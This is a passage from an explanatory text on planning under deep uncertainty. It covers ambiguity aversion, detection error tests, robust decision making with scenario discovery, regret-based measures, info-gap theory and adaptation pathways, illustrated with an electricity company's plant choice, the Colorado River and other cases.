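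The result is a ceiling on the range, not an estimate of it. It allows next year's expected growth to be as low as the actual growth seen in about one year in forty. The ceiling is meant for forecasts one period ahead. If the company applied it in each of the next twenty years, demand could end up anywhere from 18 percent below today's level to 165 percent above it, a range too wide to help choose a power station.

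### A test for a stable world

Hansen and Sargent, who developed the multiplier model, use a different test, based on how well past data can distinguish the planner's reference model from the worst case the planner fears. Suppose one of these two models produced the data, and a statistician picks whichever fits it better. The detection error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one, averaged over the two models. If this probability is near 50 percent, the data can hardly distinguish the models, so the fear is reasonable. If it is near zero, the data would almost certainly have shown the worst case to be true if it were.

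Suppose the models differ only in their mean, by w standard deviations. With T independent observations, the statistician picks the model whose mean is closer to the observed average. An error occurs if that average strays more than halfway towards the wrong mean. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture based on a 2009 paper by Francisco Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, gives the formula:

detection error probability = Φ(−w√T/2)

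Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The lecture applies the formula to 235 quarters of American consumption, which grew by about 0.5 percent a quarter with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. At a detection error probability of 10 percent, w is about 0.17. In the worst case a household may fear, growth is then about 0.08 points lower per quarter, or 1.65 percent a year instead of 1.98 percent.

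For the electricity company, the same 10 percent standard gives a range that narrows as the record gets longer, while the two-standard-deviation limit stays where it is:

| Years of data | Expected growth, detection test | Expected growth, two-standard-deviation limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% to 3.9% | −1% to 5% |
| 25 | 1.2% to 2.8% | −1% to 5% |
| 100 | 1.6% to 2.4% | −1% to 5% |

Whether the range should narrow depends on whether the mean stays the same. If it does, a hundred years of data are good evidence about next year, and a company that kept its original range would be ignoring them. After four years, the statistician could tell whether the mean was permanently two standard deviations too low, with about a 2 percent chance of error. But if the mean shifts unpredictably, a century of growth near 2 percent does not rule out a low mean next year. Demand for power in the 1950s, when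 households were buying their first refrigerators, may be a poor guide to demand when they are buying batteries.

The detection test also helps in the multiplier model, where it is hard to judge directly what value to give θ, the planner's trust in the reference distribution. The same θ can imply a mild fear in one model of the economy and a fear that data would easily refute in another, so QuantEcon recommends holding the detection error probability fixed instead of θ. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) applies detection theory to a formulation that resembles the smooth ambiguity model.

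Both tests still require judgement, because someone has to choose 10 percent or two standard deviations, but a company can adopt these conventions before it knows which plan they favour. By the lecture's formula, doubt alone can explain the high average return on American stocks only with a detection error probability of about 3 percent, which is harder to defend than 10 percent.

The detection test shows how little the company can settle with past data in the plant example. At the 10 percent standard, it would need records of roughly 150 comparable cases to exclude a 43 percent chance of low demand when the best estimate is one third. It would need over 5,000 to narrow the range enough for the large plant to be the better choice.

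### Asking managers and households

Researchers can also ask people how unsure they are. For *Uncertainty is More Than Risk*, Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) added a question to a long-running survey of German manufacturers. At the start of each quarter, senior managers estimated the chance that their sales would rise that quarter. They could give one number, give a range, or say they did not know.

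Ilut and Schneider report that 25 percent of the firms gave a range in any given quarter and 70 percent did so at least once over four years. In the 2020 draft, which covers 569 firms from 2013 to 2017 and leaves out managers who were certain of the answer, the figures are 28 and 76 percent. Either way, ranges were common even for a routine quantity only three months ahead. Managers know far more about such a quantity than an electricity company knows about demand in twenty years.

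The average range was 20 percentage points wide. A typical firm switched to ranges about once every five quarters and went back to single numbers after about two. The share of ranges jumped during the Greek debt crisis of 2015, especially among exporters and large firms. When asked why they might give a range, managers most often said that business had been unusual or that they expected it to be.

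Poor numeracy does not seem to explain why some managers gave ranges. Their firms were about as likely as the others to use statistical analysis (57 percent) or scenario analysis (67 percent). But managers who gave ranges forecast no better than those who gave single numbers. In both groups, low estimates of the chance that sales would rise were too low, and high estimates were too high. Only some of the ranges contained the actual frequency of sales increases, so many were too narrow or in the wrong place.

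The midpoints of the ranges were about 10 points lower than the single probabilities, but a range doesn't seem to be just a sign of pessimism. Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2021) later found in *Uncertainty and Change* that managers at German manufacturers were more uncertain after both unusually high and unusually low growth.

Household surveys have used both stated ranges and choices between bets. Ilut and Schneider describe a study by Pamela Giustinelli and colleagues in the US Health and Retirement Study, which asked older Americans without dementia about their chances of developing it and of needing long-term care. In surveys of this type, people usually give a probability first and can then replace it with a range if they are unsure. About half of the respondents in the study were unsure of the odds. They were much surer about needing care when asked to suppose they had dementia.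 Conditional questions might also narrow a planning team's ranges by showing which part of a forecast the team is unsure about.

Stephen Dimmock and colleagues asked members of the American Life Panel to choose between bets with known and unknown odds. The more ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own stocks, held a smaller share of their portfolio in stocks, and were less diversified. In a British survey with real payments, Adeline Delavande and colleagues found women less averse to ambiguity than men, whereas earlier studies had found them more averse to risk. This suggests that researchers cannot infer one attitude from the other.

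### Why a stated range is not a belief set

A belief set in the multiple priors model describes how a person chooses, not what they would tell a survey, so a manager's stated range can't be put straight into the model. Suppose two managers both put the chance of low demand between 20 and 40 percent. One plans for the midpoint, 30 percent, so her belief set has one member. The other values each plan at whichever end of the range is worse for it, so his belief set runs from 20 to 40 percent. A third manager might say "30 percent" and still refuse every bet that would lose money at 40 percent.

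Ilut and Schneider draw two narrower conclusions from stated ranges. First, someone with a single subjective probability for each event should be able to state it, so the fact that people often give ranges is evidence that many do not think that way. Second, if people who act more cautiously also state wider ranges, researchers can use the ranges to rank people by confidence, or to compare one person's confidence from quarter to quarter.

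The second conclusion depends on that extra assumption, and even the first needs care. A person who has settled on 30 percent might still answer "20 to 40" to show how far the number could move as more information arrives. Ilut and Schneider call for research comparing people's stated ranges with their choices, which would show how often this happens.

### Ambiguity aversion in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found the pattern Ellsberg saw when he informally questioned colleagues, but it varies a good deal from person to person. In a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, people stated their prices for bets on four urns. One had a known mix of balls, one had an unknown mix, and in the other two a lottery with known odds decided the mix. An expected utility maximiser with no reason to favour either colour would value all four equally. Halevy concluded that no single theory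 explained everyone's prices.

The way experimenters pay people also affects how much ambiguity aversion they measure. They often pay for one decision chosen at random, so that people take every decision seriously. But someone who bets on red in one question and black in another can treat the random draw as a coin toss that cancels the ambiguity. Baillon, Halevy and Li found in 2022 that this payment method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion, and that about half of the ambiguity-averse people combined their decisions this way.

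People sometimes prefer unknown odds. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found in 1991 that people who felt knowledgeable about a subject, such as football or politics, would rather bet on their own judgement than on a lottery they considered equally likely to pay, but preferred the lottery when they felt ignorant. In a 2015 survey of the experiments, Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen found that people also tend to seek ambiguity when a gain is unlikely or a loss is fairly likely. Most of the classic evidence for ambiguity aversion comes from gains with moderate odds, such as an even chance of winning $100.

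These exceptions matter in business because a company that wants to be cautious cannot rely on its managers' instincts. Engineers who know one technology well may favour it even when its prospects are ambiguous. Managers who expect a loss may be drawn to a project with unknown odds because it offers some hope of avoiding the loss.

### Expected utility in the 2026 experiment

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested the theories on much richer data, from an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. As in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, one of three states had a known chance of one third, and the other two shared the rest in unknown proportions. In each of 50 rounds, 154 subjects divided a budget among three assets, each paying out in a different state. Prices changed from round to round. A subject could avoid ambiguity altogether by buying equal amounts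 of the two assets with unknown odds.

For each theory, the researchers calculated how far they would have to shrink the subject's budgets before the choices fitted. A score of 1 means the choices fit exactly, and a score of 0.9 means the subject wasted up to 10 percent of the budget by the theory's standards. The researchers compared the results with those of 168 people in an otherwise identical experiment where each of the three states had a known chance of one third.

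Choices were as consistent with expected utility under unknown odds as under known odds, and the two sets of scores were statistically indistinguishable. But expected utility did not fit very well in either case. With unknown odds, no subject fitted it exactly and fewer than a third scored above 0.9:

| Theory, with unknown odds | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal odds | 28.6% |
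| Weighted average of the worst and best cases | 39.6% |
| Any rule that uses equal odds and prefers better chances of a higher payoff | 44.8% |
| Any rule that also lets the unknown odds vary from choice to choice | 68.2% |

The main result is that unknown odds did not make people's choices less consistent with expected utility overall, but this does not show that people ignored the ambiguity. With known odds, most departures from expected utility were inconsistencies or plain mistakes, such as choosing a worse chance of a higher payoff. When the odds were unknown, a model with several priors could explain about half of the typical departure.

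The last row of the table is an upper limit on what ambiguity models can explain, because it covers ambiguity seeking as well as aversion and because a more flexible theory always fits at least as well as a special case of it. To check whether flexibility alone explained the better fit, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who used equal odds but made random errors. The added flexibility improved the fit more for real subjects than for simulated ones, which supports a real effect. Running the same test on the people who knew the odds would also have been useful.

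The specific model in the second row does less well. It fitted 43 percent of subjects better than the rules with equal odds did, but those rules fitted 45 percent better. The researchers could not test the smooth ambiguity model in the same way because its predictions depend on three unknown functions. The experiment therefore supports models of ambiguity aversion as descriptions of some people, but not as a general account of behaviour.

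It also roughly indicates how wide people's belief sets are. In the model from the second row, a subject puts a weight α on the worse of the two unknown states and 1 − α on the better one. An α of ½ corresponds to expected utility. An α of 0.65 leads to the same choices as the multiple priors model with a range of 23 to 43 percent for each unknown state, or a d of 0.1. Nearly all subjects had a best-fitting α below 0.65, and the median was only slightly above ½. An α near 1, which corresponds to ruling out nothing, fitted very badly.

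In the plant example, the company switches to the small units at a d of about 0.017 (α = 0.525), so even mild aversion would change its decision. But the subjects had no reason to think either unknown state more likely, and their ranges reflect their caution as well as their information. A company may reasonably have a much wider range for demand in twenty years.

### Setting a range for the electricity company

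A planning team can combine expert disagreement, stated ranges and past forecast errors. Suppose low demand means average growth below 1.5 percent a year over twenty years, high demand means growth above 2.5 percent, and the central forecast is 2 percent. Errors in past twenty-year forecasts had a standard deviation of 1.16 percentage points. If future outcomes vary around the forecast by the same amount, low demand and high demand each have a one-in-three chance.

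1. Each forecaster privately writes down the average growth they expect. The answers run from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. Disagreement of this kind, which Ilut and Schneider used to measure confidence, gives the narrowest range.
2. Each forecaster then gives the lowest and highest expected growth they could defend. The question has to be about the expected value, because a range of possible outcomes would include ordinary risk. The median answers are 1.4 and 2.6 percent.
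3. An analyst collects the errors of past forecasts over the same horizon, using only periods that do not overlap. Suppose there are four. At the 10 percent standard, the detection test allows expected growth to be about 1.5 points above or below the central forecast. The two-standard-deviation limit allows 2.3 points.
4. The team values each plan at its worst case within each range.

| Source of the range | Expected growth | Chance of low demand | A: large plant | B: small units | C: no building |
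|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 1.7% to 2.3% | 25–43% | 28.3 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Stated ranges | 1.4% to 2.6% | 17–53% | 13.9 | 30.6 | 17.3 |
| Past errors, detection test | 0.5% to 3.5% | 4–80% | −19.2 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Past errors, two-standard-deviation limit | −0.3% to 4.3% | 1–94% | −34.2 | 12.2 | 15.3 |

The last three columns are in millions. The small units rank first unless the company uses the widest range, in which case it builds nothing. They are the best choice if the range extends between about 0.05 and 1.7 points either side of the central forecast. The directors therefore only have to agree that the range falls within those limits, not on its exact width.

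When the choice changes between rows, a sensible default is to start with the wider of the two expert ranges. The team can extend it towards the detection range if the experts' past ranges were too narrow, as many German managers' were. The two-standard-deviation limit is the outer boundary, for cases where the market has clearly changed. This order is a practical judgement and does not follow from the theory.

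The procedure can fail in several ways. Forecasters who use the same data and methods may agree and all be wrong, which makes the first range too narrow. Four past errors are too few to give a reliable standard deviation, and some of them come from a very different economy. The last two rows also count some of the doubt twice, because past errors already include shifts in the mean as well as ordinary noise. All four ranges depend on the payoffs being right, so they would not protect the company from a new regulation that stopped it recovering its building costs.

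Someone who wants the large plant can also manipulate the range by leaving out a bad forecast from the 1970s or inviting only forecasters who agree. The team should choose the forecasters, the period and the error standard before anyone works out what each range means for the plans.

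## Testing plans against many possible futures

Changing the range of beliefs altered how the electricity company weighed its three scenarios, but not the payoffs. The payoffs also depend on assumptions about building costs, fuel prices and customers' habits, and three scenarios cover only a few combinations of these. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making for this situation. They test a plan on a computer under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, and use what they learn to improve it.

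### Running the analysis backward

In the early 1980s RAND was investing heavily in computer simulations of combat. When Britain sent a fleet to the Falkland Islands in 1982, staff who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war while the ships were still at sea. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, gave a partial answer in 1993. Even a model that cannot predict shows what would follow from each set of assumptions, and analysts can use a large, well-chosen set of runs to find out which assumptions matter for a decision.

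Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as running the analysis backward, because it starts with a plan instead of a prediction. One early user was the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, which had written a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND helped it to revisit the plan in 2007. The work had five steps:

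1. *Frame the decision.* The parties agree on their goals, their options, the main uncertainties and a model that links them. The agency counted its plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate.
2. *Run the plan through many futures.* RAND simulated the plan up to 2030 under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, recycling, groundwater, the price of imported water and water-saving technology.
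3. *Find the conditions for failure.* The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 cases. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10 percent, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers had to drop by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected.
4. *Compare the trade-offs.* The analysts set the number of failures under the 2005 plan and six alternatives against how hard each would be to carry out, because they had no good figures for the cost.
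5. *Improve the plan.* Keeping the plan's early actions but reviewing it every five years cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose to do this and also to expand its recycling and its storage of surplus water, which left 25.

The parties can then repeat the same steps with the new plan. Lempert and colleagues report that the exercise won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change. This is RAND's own account of its work, but it is plausible because people could see where the plan was weak without accepting a climate forecast.

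### Drawing a box around the failures

RAND's researchers call the third step scenario discovery. They want to describe the futures in which a plan fails in a sentence or two, so that people can discuss them as they would a scenario written by experts. Their usual tool is PRIM (the patient rule induction method), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

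Suppose the electricity company tests the large plant against two uncertainties. New electric cars and heating could add 5 to 50 percent to today's demand, and customers' own solar panels could take away 5 to 50 percent. Varying each in steps of 5 percentage points gives 100 futures. If the plant loses money whenever the panels take away at least 15 points more than the cars and heating add, it fails in 28 of them.

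PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side, such as all the futures in which the panels take away only 5 percent, and makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. Then it does the same with the smaller box. Analysts judge the boxes by two measures:

- *coverage* is the share of all the failures that lie inside the box;
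- *density* is the share of the futures inside the box that are failures.

These are some of the boxes that PRIM would produce for the large plant:

| Panels take away | Cars and heating add | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 50% or less | 100 | 28 | 100% | 28% |
| 20% or more | 35% or less | 49 | 28 | 100% | 57% |
| 25% or more | 30% or less | 36 | 26 | 93% | 72% |
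| 30% or more | 25% or less | 25 | 22 | 79% | 88% |
| 35% or more | 20% or less | 16 | 16 | 57% | 100% |

The first cuts remove only safe futures. After that, each gain in density reduces coverage, and the planners have to decide where to stop. If they choose the fourth box, they can tell the director that the large plant usually loses money when panels remove at least 30 percent of today's demand and cars and heating add no more than 25 percent. Six failures lie outside that box, and three of the futures inside it are safe. No box would fit perfectly, because failure depends on the difference between the two quantities, which makes the true boundary diagonal. Analysts can let the algorithm cut along that difference, but the result is harder to explain to a director.

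If the company had also varied the interest rate, and the rate had not affected the failures, narrowing its range would not have raised the density of failures. PRIM would then have left the interest rate out of the description.

A density of 88 percent means that the plant loses money in 22 of the 25 futures inside the box. This is not an 88 percent chance of losing money there, because nobody has yet said how likely any of those futures is.

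### Bringing probability back

Once planners know which futures make a plan fail, they still have to judge whether those futures are likely enough to matter. In robust decision making, they leave this judgment until the end, when they may only need to know whether one or two probabilities are above or below a threshold.

In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law that committed the government to covering part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. RAND modeled the cost to taxpayers under thousands of combinations of 17 assumptions. The two that made the most difference were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would decide to pay. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would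 pay uninsured owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues write that almost any other assumption would have reversed that conclusion. Congress renewed the law, and RAND says its analysis played a significant part in the debate, though that is hard to check.

The same approach works for the plant example. With the probability of medium demand held at one third, the large plant is better than the small units only if low demand is less than 35 percent likely. Forecasts of 22 and 31 percent are both below that threshold, so the director doesn't need to choose between them.

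Planners can also use the threshold to find a better plan. Suppose the company could build the large plant and sign a contract to sell spare power to a neighbouring utility. The contract costs 20 million under high or medium demand and brings in 45 million under low demand, so the plant would earn 100, 30 or 5 million.

| Chance of low demand | A: large plant | A with the contract | B: small units |
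|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.7 | 57.7 | 49.7 |
| 35% | 40.7 | 43.4 | 40.7 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 29.2 | 31.7 |

The plant with the contract is the best of the three plans when the probability of low demand is between about 31 and 43 percent, the range where the choice between A and B was closest. The disagreement remains, because a company that judged each plan by its worst case across the forecasters' full range, from 20 to 50 percent, would still build the small units.

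### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest, along with farms there and in Mexico. A 1922 compact divided 15 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) equally between four upstream and three downstream states, and a 1944 treaty allotted Mexico another 1.5 million. In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began studying whether the river could meet these demands over the next fifty years. RAND's role, described in its report *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*, was to find the system's vulnerabilities and compare ways of dealing with them.

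The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which made 23,508 futures. The flow sequences came from historical records, reconstructions of the distant past, and climate models. For each future, the analysts simulated the river and its 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. They focused mainly on two goals. The flow from the upper to the lower basin had to average at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

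Scenario discovery showed that the lower basin's supply was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and included an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions. The upper basin was vulnerable to a decline in flow that appeared only in projections.

Next the analysts tested four packages of measures, including conservation, desalination and wastewater reuse. Each measure would start only when reservoirs or flows fell below a set level. In the futures with declining flow, the broadest package and one designed for reliability left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, and cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year. A package designed to protect the environment cost $4.75 to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The region then developed the options with the least regret.

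All four packages failed in many futures. Evan Bloom, who extended the analysis in 2015, calculated that if a severe decline in flow was about 30 percent likely, the measures in the study would probably not be enough. The region would then need larger changes, such as water markets or new ways of pricing water.

The river has since stayed dry. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), it averaged 12.4 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to 2024, less than in the eight-year drought that defined the lower basin's vulnerability. The bureau wrote this for a new analysis of how to run the reservoirs after 2026, in which it again declined to weight the futures because scientists do not agree on how likely any of them is. It tested each option against 400 flow sequences. A conference abstract from RiverWare (2026), whose software the modellers use, gives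 the same number for the final version.

In January, the Bureau of Reclamation warned in its draft *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) that in critically dry futures "even large and unprecedented reductions" in deliveries may not stabilise the reservoirs. In August, the government adopted a ten-year framework with a wide operating range and issued guidelines for only the first two years (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). The bureau could use simulations to find which rules worked best in dry futures, but could not use them to settle how seven states should share the cuts.

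### What counts as robust

A robust plan performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, but planners can measure that in several ways. In the plant example the answer changes with the measure:

| Measure | A: large plant | B: small units | C: no building | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst payoff (maximin) | −40 | 10 | 15 | C |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 60 | 50 | 105 | B |
| Average regret | 20 | 21.7 | 45 | A |
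| Scenarios in which no plan does better | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Scenarios in which it earns at least 10 million | 2 | 3 | 3 | B and C |
| Scenarios in which its regret is at most 50 million | 2 | 3 | 2 | B |

RAND's analysts often count futures, as in the last three rows. A fixed standard, such as earning at least 10 million, suits a company with a legal or financial requirement to meet. Regret is more useful when results depend so much on outside conditions that no single standard would be fair in all of them. Counting ignores how badly a plan fails. The large plant would still be best in two scenarios out of three even if it lost 4,000 million in the third.

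Planners can also count sets of probabilities instead of scenarios. Of all possible combinations of probabilities for high, medium and low demand, the large plant has the highest expected payoff in 55 percent, the small units in 41 percent and building nothing in 4 percent. The company should not rely too heavily on these percentages, because treating every combination as equally important again applies the principle of insufficient reason, this time to the probabilities instead of the scenarios.

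Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, compared such measures on a much larger problem. They simulated a Swiss energy system with net-zero emissions in 2050 under 1,000 scenarios and asked how the country should use its limited supply of wood residues, manure and other biomass. Regret here is the extra cost, measured in millions of Swiss francs a year.

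| Main use of biomass | Scenarios in which it is best | Average regret | Regret exceeded in 10% of scenarios | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels and chemicals | 26.2% | 39 | 115 | 562 |
| Chemicals | 26.2% | 65 | 197 | 816 |
| Biofuel | 20.9% | 59 | 150 | 702 |
| Hydrogen | 11.7% | 186 | 351 | 593 |
| Biomethane | 10.6% | 55 | 96 | 677 |
| Current use, mostly heating | 0% | 3,206 | 4,215 | 5,310 |

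Concentrating on chemicals ties for first in the number of scenarios where it is best, but it has the largest maximum regret of the five new strategies. Hydrogen has the second-lowest maximum regret but by far the highest average regret of the five. Combining fuels and chemicals comes first or second on every measure, and the current use of biomass is far behind on all of them. The Swiss government could therefore decide to stop using biomass mainly for heating without agreeing on a measure, but it would need to agree on one to rank the strategies in the middle.

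### Two decisions that depend on the rule

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret to climate policy. Economists use integrated assessment models, which link the economy to the climate, to estimate how fast to cut emissions, but these models disagree. The team built 100 models by combining five projections of population and growth, five estimates of the damage from warming, two climate models and two versions of the cost of cutting emissions. They found the best policy for each model, then tested each policy in all 100.

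The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy that maximises average welfare, with equal weight on every model, reaches net zero nearly thirty years later. The dates differ because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount causes four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases come from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth. Under the minimax regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C, whereas some of the other policies lead to 5°C in some models.

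The team had few alternative models of abatement costs, so the set varies much more in the damage from warming than in the cost of preventing it. This may understate the regret from cutting emissions too fast. The policies also cannot change as people learn more.

The policy with the lowest *average* regret also decarbonises by 2050, which is a further puzzle. If regret is lost welfare, and the weights and candidate policies are the same, the plan with the lowest average regret always has the highest average welfare. Wiest and colleagues point out the same equivalence for costs, and it holds in the plant example, where equal weights and average regret both favour the large plant. The two averages in the climate study must therefore differ in units, weights or candidates. Rennels and colleagues did work out the equal-weights policy separately from the 100 candidates. So the thirty-year gap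 may not be due entirely to aversion to regret.

The other case has much lower stakes. In *Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity*, Palaisti (2026) asked how a bank should divide new loans among 16 industries under four scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. The network does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. Palaisti estimated the chance that borrowers in each industry would default in each scenario, and limited each industry to 12.5 percent of the loans, so the bank had to lend to at least eight industries.

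Seven industries are among the safest eight in all four scenarios. The eighth is entertainment and recreation in two scenarios and the car industry in the other two. Equal weights and maximin both put the last 12.5 percent of the bank's lending into entertainment. Minimax regret splits it, with 8.87 percent for entertainment and 3.63 percent for cars. This lowers the maximum regret by 29.1 percent, or about $0.28 million on $100 billion of lending, but raises the average regret across the scenarios by about half that amount.

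The gain from splitting the loans depends on the limit for each industry. With a limit of 25 percent, the bank needs only four industries, and the gain disappears because the same four are safest in every scenario. Palaisti also varied how the bank's industries correspond to those in the scenarios, and in some versions the gain fell below 3 percent. Splitting the loans helps only when the scenarios disagree about a borderline industry.

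In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Cai (2025) reviews such methods and judges that maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so. The electricity company's case fits that view, since it would build nothing under maximin. In the lending study, maximin did no better than equal weights at limiting regret when Palaisti scored loans only by their expected losses. When the score also included the extra interest that lenders charge for credit risk, maximin cut the maximum regret by more than half compared with equal weights, and minimax regret cut it by 69.1 percent. But a less conservative rule does not always lead to a less cautious policy. Minimax regret led to faster emissions cuts than averaging did because the largest regrets came from doing too little. If the largest regrets had come from spending too much on cuts, the same rule would have led to slower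 ones.

### Info-gap theory

In robust decision making, analysts spread their tests across the whole range of assumptions. Info-gap theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best guess and works outward. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) list its three ingredients as a model, a performance requirement and a description of the uncertainty. Planners use them to calculate how wrong the guess can be before a plan misses the requirement:

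robustness of a plan = the largest h for which the plan meets the requirement everywhere within a distance h of the best guess

Suppose the electricity company's best guess is that each scenario has a one-third chance, and it requires an expected payoff of at least 30 million. If only the chances of high and low demand are in doubt, the large plant meets the requirement as long as the guess is wrong by no more than 8 percentage points. The small units meet it with an error of up to 19 points, so the company would choose them. Building nothing never meets it. If the company required 42 million, only the large plant would qualify, and an error of 1 point would make it fall short. The choice switches from the small units to the large plant at a requirement of about 40.7 million. Ben-Haim advises choosing a plan that gives a good enough result even if the guess is far off, instead of the plan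 that gives the best result under a guess that is probably wrong.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, objects that info-gap theory tests plans only near the best guess, which under deep uncertainty may be far from the truth. Suppose the best guess for annual growth in demand is 2 percent, and anything from −1 to 5 percent is plausible. One plan works only if growth is between 0.5 and 3.5 percent. Another works everywhere except between 2.8 and 3 percent. Growth can differ from the guess by 1.5 points before the first plan fails, but by only 0.8 points before the second does. Info-gap theory therefore ranks the first plan as more robust, even though it fails over half the plausible range and the second fails over only a thirtieth. Sniedovich also argues that the method is a form of maximin, because it judges each plan by the worst case within a given distance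 of the guess.

Ben-Haim replies that the distance has no upper limit, so the method does not confine planners to a neighbourhood. He also distinguishes it from maximin, in which planners must know how bad things can get, whereas info-gap theory requires them to know only what result they need. This is an advantage when nobody can agree on the limits of the range, but it does not resolve the problem in the example, because the calculation stops at the first failure, however far the range extends.

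If a plan gets steadily worse as the error grows, a planner loses little by stopping the search at the first failure. If the plan can fail in one narrow set of conditions and recover beyond them, the planner needs a wider search. In 2012, Jim Hall, Robert Lempert and others applied both methods to the same climate policy problem and reached similar but not identical recommendations.

### Choosing which futures to test

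A weakness of a wider search is that its results depend on which futures the analysts include. In the solar panel example, the large plant failed in 28 percent of the futures. If the company had assumed that panels could take away at most 30 percent of demand, it would have tested 60 futures and found that the same plant failed in 6 of them, or 10 percent.

The Bureau of Reclamation tested options for the Colorado River on 400 flow sequences. It took 200 of them from three existing sets. An algorithm picked the other 200 to be as different as possible from those already chosen, so that the tests would include rare patterns. The Bureau first removed 996 of the 5,600 sequences in one source because they were very wet and their high flows seemed dubious. These choices are sensible for finding weaknesses, but they mean that an option that works in 60 percent of the sequences does not have a 60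 percent chance of working. Comparing two options on the same 400 sequences is safer, though adding wet sequences could still change the ranking if one option does better in wet years and the other in dry ones.

Maximin and minimax regret depend on the worst case, so one extreme future can change which plan is best under either rule while barely affecting a count of futures. The Swiss study's largest regrets come from a sample of 1,000 scenarios, and a bigger sample would probably contain larger ones.

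A model that is required to match the past can still produce a wide range of futures. In a 2000 study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, David Robalino and Robert Lempert kept only futures whose assumptions reproduced the economy from 1950 to 2000. A search algorithm found 1,611 widely differing futures that met this test, and their emissions in the middle of this century varied as much as tenfold.

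The model also limits what analysts can test, and building one with the people affected takes a long time. Pei and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, a language model, to turn written descriptions of two hypothetical problems into working computer models, one of pollution in a lake and the other of a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. The computer models matched the descriptions after a few rounds of human correction. This is reasonable evidence that language models can speed up the first draft of a model, although the lake problem is a standard one whose public code may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

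Checking a model against a written description cannot show whether the description left something out. The researchers avoided a slower version of ChatGPT because it kept adding components nobody had mentioned, making the models more complicated than necessary. A planning team worried about omissions might prefer the slower version for that reason.

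## Revising plans as information arrives

The Southern California water plan improved most when the agency decided to review it every five years. Adaptive planners build such reviews in from the start. They commit only to the steps that cannot wait and choose indicators to watch, called signposts. For each signpost they set a trigger, the value at which they will take a next step they have already prepared.

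### Adaptation pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines signposts and triggers with a map of possible sequences of actions. The map is built around tipping points, where conditions have changed so much that an action no longer meets the plan's goal. The timing of a tipping point depends on the scenario, so each action has a range of "sell-by" dates.

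Their example is the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. The planners find the tipping points as follows:

1. *Set a measurable target.* Water shortages should occur no more than once in ten years.
2. *Find the conditions for failure.* The planners estimate how many centimetres of lake water users need in an average, a dry and an extremely dry year, and compare this with what the current policy can supply.
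3. *Date the failure.* They work out when need exceeds supply in each scenario. The scenarios differ widely, with a Dutch population of 12 or 24 million in 2100. A rough date is enough, such as 40 to 60 years from now.
4. *Repeat this for every possible next action.* Joining the actions end to end gives the pathways, which the planners draw like a metro map, with a station wherever they can change from one action to another.

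These are some of the results. Lake levels are in metres above the Dutch national datum, which is close to average sea level.

| Action | Meets the target until about |
|---|---|
| Current policy with flexible water levels | 2030–2040 |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 |
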